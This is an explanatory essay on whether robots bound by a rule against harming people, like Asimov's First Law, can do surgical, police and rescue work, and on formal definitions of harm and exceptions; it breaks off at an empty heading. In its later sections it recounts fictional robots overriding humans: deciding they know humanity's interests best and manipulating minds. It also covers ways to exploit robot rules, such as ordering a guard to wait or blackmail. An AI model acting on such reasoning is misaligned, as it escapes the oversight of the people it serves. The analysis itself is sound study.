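# Can robots bound by a rule against harming people do police, fire and medical work?

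## Why would a rule against harming people stop a robot from doing these jobs?

A harm-avoidance rule forbids a machine to injure people, whatever its other instructions. The best known is the First Law of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in the early 1940s. But surgeons, police officers and firefighters injure people in the ordinary course of doing their jobs well. A surgeon cuts patients, and an officer making an arrest may dislocate someone's shoulder. Read literally, the rule would keep a robot out of much of this work. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed repairs, from redefining "harm" to leaving the decision to a person, and some solve much of the problem. But every repair requires a judgement about when it is right to hurt someone, and a flat rule was attractive because nobody would have to trust a machine with that judgement.

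### The First Law and its two clauses

The First of Asimov's three Laws appeared alone in his story "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared in "Runaround" in March 1942, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*. Asimov credited the wording to his editor, John W. Campbell, who thought the Laws were already implicit in the stories. In a 1983 introduction to his novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), Asimov recalled being tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers. He thought of robots as engineering devices with built-in safeguards, and the Laws put those safeguards into words.

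Asimov's First Law has an action clause, "A robot may not injure a human being", and an inaction clause, "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders and the Third requires it to protect itself, but each gives way to the Laws before it. (Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", protecting humanity as a whole, which overrides all three.) A robot must therefore refuse an order to perform surgery or make an arrest if carrying it out would injure somebody.

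### Three cases

A surgical robot might find a factory worker whose leg is trapped under a fallen press. He is losing blood, nobody can lift the press in time, and he will die unless someone amputates the leg in the next few minutes. The robot has the skill and the tools to do it. Amputation would disable him for life, which is an injury in any ordinary sense of the word, so the action clause forbids it. But if the robot does nothing, or only calls a surgeon who cannot arrive in time, he will die a death it could have prevented, and the inaction clause forbids that.

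The worker's consent does not allow the robot to cut off his leg, because even a plea is an order under the Second Law, which yields to the First. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article that treats the stories as tests of an engineering design, the information-technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993) observed that the First Law stops anyone from using a robot as an accomplice in self-mutilation. Read literally, that includes a man asking to lose his leg. The robot's operational duty, meaning what its job requires of it, does not permit the amputation either. Asimov's Laws do not mention jobs, and when Clarke drafted a Law Four to add this duty, he ranked it below the other Laws.

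Even if a human surgeon arrived in time, a robot following the rule literally would have to stop the operation. The surgeon's saw would injure the worker just as the robot's would, and the inaction clause forbids the robot to stand by while a human being comes to harm.

The ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen point out that a robot that may not cause harm cannot make the first incision, even in an operation that would save the patient's life (cited in Goodall, 2014, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*). Surgery injures the patient at the start and provides most of its benefit at the end, so a robot that checks each action separately against the rule would stop at the first step. Goodall found the same problem with driverless cars. A literal First Law would forbid sudden braking even to avoid a collision, because braking can give the passengers whiplash. The car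 might even refuse to shift into gear, since entering traffic carries some risk of hurting someone.

Suppose a man with a knife is closing on a woman at a railway station, and a police robot is near enough to stop him. The robot must step between them, since its own safety ranks last, but in this example he gets past it. It can then stop him only by hurting him, either by breaking his wrist or by throwing him hard on to the platform. The action clause forbids this because he is a human being, and the clause sets no other condition. But if the robot stands back, he stabs her, and the robot has breached the inaction clause.

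Faster and stronger robots would injure people less often when restraining them, but a man who struggles against a steel grip can still injure himself on it. Clarke makes a related point about robots defending themselves, which would need speed and dexterity to avoid using injurious force.

Clarke's sharpest criticism of the First Law is that it gives a robot no ground for treating an attacker differently from a victim, even if the robot can tell them apart. If a man attacks a woman with a knife and she fights back, the robot may have to restrain her to protect him. Clarke adds that the Law makes no provision for one terrorist threatening many lives, and that it would make disciplining prisoners and children difficult, which limits the use of robots in prisons and nurseries. He also notes that Asimov's robots sit inert when ordered to wait, and Asimov seems never to have settled whether the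 Laws still operate in that state. If they do not, an attacker could disable a robotic security guard by telling it to wait.

The remaining case is a woman who has fallen down a staircase in a burning building and may have a spinal injury. The smoke is getting thicker, and the robot can save her only by dragging her out. If her neck is broken, dragging her can damage the spinal cord and paralyse her. Moving her could therefore violate the rule's ban on causing harm, while leaving her could violate its ban on allowing harm through inaction. Strapping her to a board first would lower the risk to her spine but keep her in the smoke longer.

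The rescue robot may injure the casualty, whereas the surgical robot is certain to injure the worker. The First Law doesn't specify how likely an injury must be before an action is forbidden. If any risk counts, the robot cannot touch the casualty, for the same reason that Goodall's car cannot leave the driveway, but if only certain injury counts, it may do almost anything reckless. In *Beyond Asimov*, Robin Murphy and David Woods say the Laws are hard to apply to existing robots partly because real machines have limited resources and act in uncertain, changing situations.

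Asimov tried to account for a robot's ignorance in his novel *The Naked Sun*, where a character complains that roboticists have left key words out of the First Law, which really forbids a robot only from knowingly causing harm. Clarke gives the example of a robot untrained in first aid that moves an accident victim and breaks the person's spinal cord. Under the amended law, that robot has done nothing wrong. Oddly, the amendment would let a rescue robot ignorant of spinal injuries move the casualty but could stop one with a paramedic's training from doing so.

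In the amputation and the smoke rescue, the person who bears the injury also stands to gain. The worker loses a leg but keeps his life, and the casualty risks a spinal injury to escape the smoke. In the knife attack, the robot would break the attacker's wrist to protect someone else, and the attacker would gain nothing. Someone who repairs the rule by defining harm as leaving a person worse off overall may be able to say that the amputation is no harm, but the broken wrist would still harm the attacker.

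### Would half the Law do?

A robot could still harm people if the inaction clause, the apparent source of the contradiction, were removed. Asimov tried removing it in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). People in the story work for short spells in relatively harmless gamma radiation, and robots keep "rescuing" them, so officials obtain robots that cannot injure anyone but have no obligation to prevent injury. As Clarke recounts, such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it land.

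Removing the inaction clause would end the contradiction in the three cases, but the robot would then decline to act. It would leave the worker under the press, the woman to the man with the knife and the casualty in the smoke, without breaking any rule. Keeping only the inaction clause would put no limit on what the robot might do to one person to help another. "Little Lost Robot" also suggests that a robot with the full First Law might carry firefighters out of a fire along with the casualty, since they are in danger too.

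### What Asimov's own robots do

Asimov saw the difficulty early. His first robot story, "Robbie", which he began in 1939 and later collected in *I, Robot* (1950), is about a robot nursemaid. When Gloria, the little girl in its care, runs into the path of a tractor on a factory floor, Robbie snatches her up at full speed, knocking all the breath out of her. As in the smoke rescue, the robot does a small harm to prevent a greater one. Clarke reads this as Robbie judging that a moment's breathlessness was less harmful than the tractor. From stories like this, he concludes that a robot of any use to people must be able to judge how far it may breach the Laws while keeping the risk tolerable. That seems right, but it means that the robot is no longer simply following the Laws.

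"Evidence" (1946), also in *I, Robot*, has a case similar to the knife attack. Alfred Lanning, who works for the company that makes the robots, insists that the Laws forbid harming any person, guilty or not, "variety skunk, or variety angel". The robot psychologist Susan Calvin answers with the example of a madman about to set fire to a house with people in it. If the robot could stop him only by killing him, she says, it would do its best not to. If he died, the robot would need psychotherapy, because it might go mad at having broken the First Law in order to keep it "in a higher sense". Asimov therefore lets the robot act, but a police force could hardly work with officers who might break down after using force once.

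In the same conversation, Calvin discusses the suspected robot's work as a district attorney, which sends people to prison and sometimes to their deaths. She sees no breach of the Law in this, because the prosecutor only establishes facts, while the judge passes sentence, the jailer locks the prisoner up and the executioner kills.

Asimov's best-known police robot, R. Daneel Olivaw, works under similar constraints. In *The Caves of Steel*, the New York police commissioner assigns him to help the detective Elijah Baley solve a murder. Daneel looks human enough to pass among people who hate robots. EBSCO's *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov* notes that an expert in the story assures Baley that the Laws absolutely prevent a robot from intentionally harming a human. Yet at one point Daneel faces down a crowd of rioters with a blaster. According to the fan-edited wiki TV Tropes,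 his makers had issued him a gun that could never be loaded. Daneel can question suspects and bluff, but the bluff depends on the crowd taking him for a man with a working gun. A police robot that everyone recognised as harmless could not bluff this way.

In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a robot surgeon refuses to perform an operation that a patient named Andrew Martin requests, because the operation is harmful and the First Law forbids harming a human being. The operation will eventually kill Andrew by making his artificial brain decay, but the surgeon drops its objection when he says that he is a robot. Its decision depends on whether the patient counts as human, so it never has to weigh an injury against a benefit, which a surgeon at the factory would have to do.

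Clarke's "practical solution" to hard moral questions in surgery, citing *The Naked Sun*, is to keep robots out of the operating theatre. His example is a fatally ill or injured person who wants help to die at once so that doctors can use the organs to save several other people. He writes that the First Law would require a robot to protect that person unless it could judge the killing to be the least harmful strategy. This case is much harder than the amputation, and under Clarke's advice the trapped worker would die if no human surgeon were near. But the exception Clarke allows applies to both cases. A robot able to judge which course does least harm could stay in the theatre, and the outcome would then depend on how well it judged. In one of the novels, Baley says cynically that a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can think of a way to prove that the hurt is for the person's own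 good.

Asimov used the Laws as a plot device, and they were useful to him because they cause trouble. Clarke quotes him as saying that it always seemed possible to find a new angle in their 61 words. Goodall also describes them as a literary device for showing the flaws in such a system. No working robot runs on them. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, reported that when people asked Rodney Brooks of the robot maker iRobot whether his machines obeyed the Laws, he told them that he could not build the Laws in. Singer's more important reason was that armies buy armed robots specifically to harm people.

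Engineers can now give English rules directly to the AI model that controls a robot. This weakens an objection in Singer's article, which quoted the roboticist Daniel Wilson asking how anyone was supposed to program rules written in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, includes Asimov's Laws among its "manual constitutions", or sets of written rules for robots. A model given these laws still has to work out what counts as injuring someone.

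## Is a life-saving amputation harm at all?

A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a man's life has injured him, but most people would hesitate to say that the surgeon had harmed him. The simplest repair to the harm-avoidance rule therefore keeps the rule but defines harm so that good treatment does not count. The First Law's wording leaves some room for this. It forbids a robot to "injure" people or, through inaction, to let them come to "harm", and the two words need not mean the same thing.

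### Damage to the body, or being left worse off

On one view, harming someone means causing them to be in a bad condition. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version, on which one harms a person by causing "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death". Losing a leg is a disability, so on this view the amputation is a harm whatever it prevents, and a rule against harm that allows no exceptions forbids it.

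The main alternative is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off without it (Hanna 2015, *Harm*). The trapped worker would have died without the amputation, so the amputation did not harm him overall. Losing his leg still counts against the amputation, but surviving outweighs it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* lists the objections to this view, including that it makes it hard to see how anyone could harm a person while benefiting them. That same implication appeals to someone who wants the First Law to permit surgical robots.

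The counterfactual account of harm is the dominant one, but philosophers have not settled on it. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026) that it gets most standard cases of harm wrong, not only the odd ones. AI researchers use it anyway because it lets them calculate harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for example, measures the harm of an AI's decision by comparing it with a default decision the AI could have made instead.

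### Putting a number on harm

Richens and colleagues gave the comparison its best-known formula. It needs a utility, U, which is a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected, and a baseline, which is the action to compare against. For each way things could turn out, one takes the person's utility under the baseline and subtracts their utility under the action. A shortfall counts as harm and a gain counts as zero:

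expected harm = average of max(0, U under the baseline − U under the action)

Expected benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the baseline. A robot that maximises expected utility will therefore accept extra harm, however large, if it brings equal extra benefit. To make the robot more careful, they have it maximise utility minus λ times harm, where λ is its "harm aversion".

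Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but the researchers say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, and their formula explains why. Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered untreated. If a fatal reaction is unrelated to natural resistance to the disease, these people make up half of the 20%, and the expected harm is 0.1.

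The penalty sometimes takes away little of a treatment's benefit. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose that reduced symptoms most was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the dose range, a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while giving up 2% of the drug's effect.

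They also prove that if a robot's training score depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, some change in its surroundings will lead it to choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. It cannot learn to avoid harm in this sense from a count of who lived and who died. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "harm rate", the share of people who do worse under one action than under another, and points out that it can be high even when the first action is better on average.

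### The trapped worker in numbers

If the worker is certain to die without an amputation, the expected harm of amputating, compared with waiting, is zero. This holds no matter how risky the surgery is, because it cannot leave him worse off than dead. Emergencies are rarely so certain, though. Suppose waiting gives him a 10% chance of being freed in time with his leg intact, and amputating gives him a 90% chance of surviving without it. If surviving with the leg is worth 1, surviving without it 0.8 and death 0, then waiting has an expected utility of 0.10 and amputating 0.72.

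Suppose also that anyone who would survive the wait would survive the surgery too. Of 100 such workers, 10 would have kept their legs by waiting. Each loses 0.2, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Another 80 would have died under the press but survive with surgery. Each gains 0.8, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The net benefit is 0.62, which equals the difference between 0.72 and 0.10.

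The repair seems to work here, because the robot will operate unless λ is above 31, at which point it counts each unit of harm 32 times as heavily as a unit of benefit. That already sounds absurdly cautious, and Richens and colleagues used a λ of 100 for the drug, on the ground that medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm. A robot with that setting would leave the worker under the press, with a 90% chance of dying. Somebody has to choose λ, and a value that lowers a drug dose by about a tenth is disastrous in an emergency.

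The harm figure also depends on the assumption that everyone who would survive waiting would also survive surgery. If the two outcomes are independent, one in ten of the people who would survive waiting dies during surgery, and expected harm rises to 0.028. In the worst case, surgery kills exactly the people who would have lived without it.

| Who would survive both? | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Robot refuses if λ is above |
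|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would survive waiting | 0.020 | 0.640 | 31 |
| Nine in ten of them (independent outcomes) | 0.028 | 0.648 | 22 |
| None of them | 0.100 | 0.720 | 6.2 |

No trial can show which row is right. A trial could establish that 10% of people survive waiting and 90% survive surgery, but each patient gets only one of the two, so nobody observes who would have survived both. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make this objection to counterfactual definitions in general in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) explain in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that trial data are enough exactly when the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. A penalty on harm does not have that form. With λ at 10, the robot would operate in the first two rows and refuse in the third, even though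 the evidence is the same in all three.

The first row is probably closest to the truth, since a man strong enough to survive the wait is likely to be strong enough for surgery. But the robot or its designers would have to make that judgement about the case.

Sarvet and Stensrud prefer a definition that avoids this problem, interventionist harm. Under it, a treatment harms a patient if the expected outcome for patients with the same known characteristics is worse with the treatment than without it. Trials can measure that. With 0.72 against 0.10, the amputation is not a harm. They think this is closer to what doctors mean by "first, do no harm", which modern medical ethics treats as a duty to meet a standard of due care. This definition is more practical for a robot, but it makes Treatments 1 and 2 equally harmless. It also reduces "do no harm" to "choose whatever has the best expected outcome",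 so the rule adds no caution of its own.

Critics have also asked whether extra caution about harm makes sense at all. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who must play with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber revolver, each holding one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is safer. But if the six-chamber gun is the status quo, and a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved by it, the player should keep the more dangerous gun. With independent spins, switching has a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would have lived and a 6/42 chance of saving one who would have died, so doubling the weight of the harm makes the comparison 10 to 6 against switching.

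Gelman and Mikhaeil blame this on treating luck as if it were a fact about the player. They contrast it with two snakebite antidotes that fail for one-sixth and one-seventh of people, each because of a different genetic condition. The odds are the same as the player's, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so some reluctance to switch is easier to defend. They propose averaging over the luck before comparing the options. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) likewise rejects the assumption that every outcome is determined in advance, and it also treats the two spins as independent.

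Koch and colleagues reply that weighting harm is coherent if one ranks whole sets of possible outcomes, including those that do not happen. They apply the roulette numbers to a judge deciding whether to release an arrested person or impose cash bail. Bail slightly lowers the rate of rearrest, but a judge might reasonably care more about the people it pushes into crime than about those it keeps out. They add that there is more than one way to average over luck first, and that doing so usually removes the special weight on harm entirely. This seems to answer the charge of incoherence, but a robot would still need information on how much of the worker's survival depends on his constitution and how much on luck.

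### Compared with what?

So far the baseline has been waiting. If it is instead what a competent surgeon would do, the verdict reverses, even though the worker, the press and the odds are the same. Amputating is now the baseline and has an expected harm of zero, while waiting has an expected harm of 0.64 and a benefit of only 0.02. A higher λ now strengthens the case for operating.

Richens and colleagues accept this. They treat the baseline as part of the question, to be chosen by whoever is asking. In one of their examples, a doctor who withholds a treatment that clinical guidelines require has harmed the patient. In another, a passer-by with no duty of care who does nothing has only failed to benefit the patient. So somebody has to decide whether the robot is more like the doctor or the passer-by before it can work out whether leaving the worker would harm him.

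Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object strongly to using the absence of treatment as the baseline for harm, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. If a robot used its own inaction as the baseline for both clauses of the First Law, the inaction clause would forbid nothing, because inaction could never leave anyone worse off than that baseline.

Another possible baseline is a human expert. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert using software that helps make predictions with the same expert working alone. A surgical robot held to a similar standard would count as harming the worker whenever it did worse than a surgeon would have done, even if no surgeon could have reached him.

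Beckers, Chockler and Halpern replace the baseline action with a "default utility", a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harm. In their example, a patient can take medication that keeps them stable at a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that cures them completely but has a small probability p of killing them. If the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has lived with the medication for years and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.5p. Their figures for Treatments 1 and 2 also differ from those of Richens and colleagues. Taking a cure as the default and comparing all the options, they find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because some who die after it would have lived on Treatment 2. They put the harm from Treatment 2 at 20%.

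A robot with more than two options faces a further difficulty. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent a tuberculosis example in which a new treatment replaces the old one if it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off:

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
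- Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth, without side effects, and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. Moving from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones therefore looks like an improvement at each step but leaves most patients worse off. A robot that kept one baseline and counted the size of each loss, as Richens and colleagues do, would avoid this circular ranking because each treatment would get a single score. But standards of care change as treatments improve, and a baseline tied to them would change too.

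Some designers decline to define harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) leaves people to name the harmful event in ordinary language, and the AI can consider several readings of it as a precaution. A guardrail then withholds any prediction if releasing it would raise the probability of that event by at least a set amount, compared with withholding it. A similar guardrail on a surgical robot would block a life-saving amputation if the named event were "a person loses a limb", but not if it were "a person dies". The guardrail would still compare acting with doing nothing, and people would make the hard choice when they worded the event.

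### When something else would have done the same damage

Suppose a careless robot crushes the worker's leg a second before the press would have fallen on it. The worker is no worse off than he would have been, so on the simple comparison the robot has not harmed him. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes a standard example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack made no difference to whether he lived, but it plainly harmed him. The paper also gives a military example, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp just as rebels are about to kill the people living there. A rule that used the simple comparison would let a robot kill anyone who was about to die anyway.

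Beckers and colleagues therefore define harm in terms of causes. An action harms someone if the outcome is below the default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held as they actually were while the action changes. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives. They call it "strict harm" if the alternative would also not in fact have turned out worse.

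The amputation closely resembles their example of a self-driving car. The car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but Bob, its driver, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, injuring him less badly than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car has harmed him but not strictly harmed him. Likewise, if the default is that the worker keeps both legs, the robot harms him but does not strictly harm him. A rule against harm would therefore forbid the operation unless it covered only strict harm. Bob also complains that he could have swerved to safety if the car had warned him. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. The worker could make a similar complaint if there had been a jack within the robot's reach.

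Richens and colleagues think this definition implies harm in cases where there is none. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer as having harmed the soldier. Likewise, a rescue robot might stay out of a burning room because its weight would bring the ceiling down on the casualty. If the smoke then killed her, the definition would count the robot as having harmed her, though it is hard to see what the robot did wrong.

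Richens and colleagues address this by choosing which causal routes to count. A thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so prevents a better thief from taking $2, has harmed him if they count only the theft's direct effect. But when someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death, they count the torture that the shot prevented, so the shooter has not harmed him overall. The two cases have the same causal structure, and Richens and colleagues tell them apart partly by why the person acted. This brings in intention, as the doctrine of double effect also does. The amputation takes the worker's leg if we count only direct effects, but it saves his life if we count everything. Counting everything is the sensible choice, but the formula does not specify it. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes instead that only some alternatives are relevant to a given situation, but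 a robot would still need to work out which ones.

### If the worker says no

The worker may be conscious and tell the robot to leave his leg alone. If he would rather die than live without it, the formula counts the amputation as harm, because the utilities are meant to be his own. But he might agree with every number above and still refuse, because it is his leg and he wants to decide. Amputating it would then wrong him even though it would leave him better off by his own utilities.

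The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's definition of harm would cover this. Rabenberg's *Harm* describes it as a "will-oriented" conception, on which a harm is a condition that clashes badly enough with a person's will. A rule using this definition would protect the worker who refuses, but it would also protect the man with the knife, who does not want a broken wrist. Medicine handles refusal with a separate requirement of consent, and a robot's designers would probably do better to copy that than to build consent into the definition of harm.

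### The man with the knife

None of these definitions does much to justify the police robot's use of force. Suppose the outcome for the attacker scores 1 if he is unhurt and 0.9 if his wrist is broken. Compared with the robot standing back, breaking his wrist does him a harm of 0.1 and no benefit. The robot should surely be allowed to stop him even if he would have escaped a murder conviction, so it isn't enough to argue that the robot benefits him by sparing him one.

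The injury would not count as harm only if the baseline already included it. If the robot's action were compared with that of a trained officer who would have broken the attacker's wrist, the attacker would be no worse off when the robot broke it. But using that baseline assumes that the officer would be right to break his wrist, which is the question at issue. Lowering the attacker's default utility because he cannot expect to come away unhurt makes the same assumption.

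If the robot adds up gains and losses across people, it should stop the attacker when the woman would otherwise die, because this raises her utility by 1 and lowers his by 0.1. (With λ above 9, it would still stand back and let her die.) But Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give the familiar case of Billy, a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ. Maximising total utility would mean kidnapping him and taking his organs. Summing also implies that enough moderate headaches outweigh a premature death, which the philosopher Alastair Norcross says most people reject.

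Beckers and colleagues can protect Billy by choosing a default in which everyone stays in their present state of health. Taking his organs then harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. They also suggest a penalty for actions whose harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group, which can be a single person. But that penalty would protect the attacker too, since he is the only person the robot would hurt.

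Suppose the robot could save the woman only by shoving a bystander into the attacker's path, breaking the bystander's wrist. The figures are the same as for breaking the attacker's wrist, with 0.1 lost and 1 gained, but most people would let the robot break only the attacker's wrist. Measuring harm more precisely does not answer Clarke's complaint that the First Law treats attacker and victim alike, because the rule would still have to mention who is attacking whom.

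## Can exceptions or ranked duties be written into the rule?

A man with a broken wrist is worse off however harm is defined, so the rule has to allow some harms if police robots are to use force. Asimov tried several amendments in his fiction, and logicians and ethicists have since written others precise enough to run on a computer. Most can be made to permit a broken wrist or an amputation, but they tend to permit other harms too.

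### Deleting the inaction clause

The shortest amendment is to delete the inaction clause, as the officials in "Little Lost Robot" do. The robot then has no reason to stop the man with the knife or free the trapped worker.

The shortened Law is also less safe than it looks. The robot with the falling weight kills someone in two steps without breaking it. Letting go of the weight injures nobody while the robot can still catch it, and failing to catch it is only inaction, which the shortened Law does not forbid.

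A police robot could use the same trick on the attacker. It could start a steel shutter closing on his arm, knowing it could stop the shutter, and then let it close. But it could do the same to his victim. A designer could close the loophole by counting it as an injury when a robot fails to stop something it started. That restores the inaction clause for dangers the robot created, which seems sensible, but it also means the robot again stands by during the attack.

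### Letting the robot do the lesser harm

Some of Asimov's other stories keep both clauses and let a robot do a small harm to prevent a greater one. Clarke quotes one in which a machine may harm a person only minimally, and "only to save a greater number". In another, a character explains that trying to judge people's talent, intelligence or usefulness would delay robots until they were effectively immobilised: "So we go by numbers." Counting people is quick and needs little information. It also treats everyone equally, which would matter to a public that had to live with police robots.

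Applied strictly, though, counting gives poor answers. The amputation injures and saves the same man, so a rule that allowed harm only to save a greater number would forbid it. In the knife attack, with one attacker and one victim, the robot may break the man's wrist to save the woman's life if it compares the severity of injuries as well as the number of people. But if it could stop him only by killing him, it would be taking one life to save one. If two men were attacking her and only lethal force would save her, it would have to kill two people to save one, which the rule would forbid.

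A robot that accepts lesser harms is also open to blackmail. Clarke points out that a person might try to make a robot injure someone by threatening to kill himself unless it obeys. If the robot believes the threat and compares only the harms, it should break a stranger's arm to save the blackmailer.

In Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots formulate the Zeroth Law, which puts the safety of humanity above that of any individual. A roboticist in the novel objects that no one can point to an injury to humanity the way they can see an injury to a person. A robot concedes that the new law deals with "vague groups and probabilities".

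The Zeroth Law would not help the worker or the woman at the station, because humanity will survive whatever happens to them. But it could let a robot hurt people who are not attacking anyone, if the robot predicted a large enough benefit to humanity. According to Clarke, the robots in Asimov's later novels decide that they are the best judges of humanity's interests, and a telepathic one manipulates people's minds.

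### Adding a duty to do the job

Clarke's Law Four requires a robot to do the job it was programmed for. He inferred it from a remark, in one of the stories, that the company designs its robots for specific tasks. The law is meant only to spare people from having to keep telling their robots to get on with their work.

Law Four cannot permit surgery or the use of force, because it ranks below the ban on injury. A surgical robot's duty to operate ends as soon as operating would injure someone, which happens at the first incision.

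Ranking a robot's job duties above the First Law would let the surgical robot amputate and the police robot break the man's wrist. But in a strict ranking the higher duty takes priority however little is at stake, so people's safety would depend on whoever defined the robot's duties. For example, a police robot whose first duty was to make arrests could drive through a crowd to catch a shoplifter.

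Giving the two duties equal rank creates a different problem, deadlock, which Asimov used in "Runaround". A robot in that story has a weak order to approach a source of danger and an unusually strong drive to protect itself, so it circles the danger at the distance where the two balance. A police robot might circle the man with the knife in the same way. Clarke proposes programming robots to recognise a deadlock and then choose arbitrarily, but few people would accept that as a policy on the use of force.

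### Exceptions for surgeons and police officers

A more promising amendment would specify who may authorise an injury. The rule might read "A robot may not injure a human being unless a licensed surgeon orders it as treatment", with a similar exception for a police officer making an arrest. Hospitals and police forces already restrict who may cut people or use force on them, so such exceptions are familiar.

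Exceptions and ranked duties require two kinds of rule, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls constitutive and regulative norms. Constitutive norms define what counts as what, such as who counts as a licensed surgeon. Regulative norms set out what people must, may or must not do, such as what a surgeon's order permits.

It is hard to decide whose orders a robot should obey. Asimov's Laws give nobody special authority, so any human being can countermand another's order, as Clarke notes. In one story, the robots wonder whether they must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent man who does not understand the consequences of his order. They decide to obey only people who are fit "by mind, character, and knowledge". One robot then concludes that its robot companion is fitter than any of the humans.

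A licence number avoids that sort of reasoning, but people can steal or forge one. With the exception, a criminal who had a surgeon's password could make a robot cut someone, which the original First Law would have prevented. He might not even need the password if he could divide the crime between robots. In an example Clarke takes from Asimov, one robot obeys an order to add a chemical to a glass of milk, another serves it, and the person who drinks it dies.

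The exception can also fail when nobody is cheating. If no surgeon can reach the factory by radio, the worker dies under the press. The designers might add "or a paramedic, if no surgeon is available", but they would then have to decide what the robot should do if the worker refuses, or if the surgeon names the wrong leg. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) say in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* that listing all the exceptions to a norm in advance would be difficult, if not impossible. People add them as they go along, and often contradict what they said before. Their system is designed to work out what is permissible from a stream of conflicting instructions.

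Logicians call a rule defeasible if it holds unless a stronger one overrides it. A robot using such rules can withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives, as in *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025). For example, "Do not cut people" could be a defeasible rule that a surgeon's order overrides.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested a ban with an exception on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to push a cube across a three-by-three grid whose centre square was off limits. A yellow sign meant that it had to take the cube to a checkpoint first. If the cube reached the checkpoint without entering the centre, the sign turned green, and a permission to enter the centre overrode the ban. Otherwise, the sign turned red and the robot had to stop. The researchers compare this to scanning a key card at a checkpoint.

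The exception worked. The arm pushed the cube into the centre on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have while the ban applied, and on 53.5% when the sign gave permission. But it kept the cube out of forbidden squares throughout only 64.7% of its 400 runs, though this was about six times as often as a robot without the legal rules. A version that knew exactly where the cube was managed 93%, so most of the failures came from the robot mispredicting where its push would leave the cube. Adding a 4 cm safety margin raised the figure from 64.7% to 88.7%. A police robot would have to recognise much harder things, such as whether the object in a man's hand is a knife.

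Even the rule "stay out of the centre square" had several meanings, and Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under different readings of it. The robot complied in 66% of runs if no part of the cube could touch the square at any point on its path, but in 98% if the rule applied only to the middle of the cube, and only when the cube was at rest. A legislator drafting the rule would probably not have noticed that its wording left this choice open.

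They also tried changing the rules in the middle of a run. In 112 of 400 runs, this cancelled a permission while the cube was in the centre. A backup rule then required the robot to move the cube out, and three-quarters of the cubes caught in the centre were out by the next step. Surgery is harder to reverse. If the surgeon's authority lapses when the saw is halfway through the bone, the robot may do more harm by stopping than by finishing. The exception would therefore need another rule for how to end an operation that has become unauthorised.

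### Double effect

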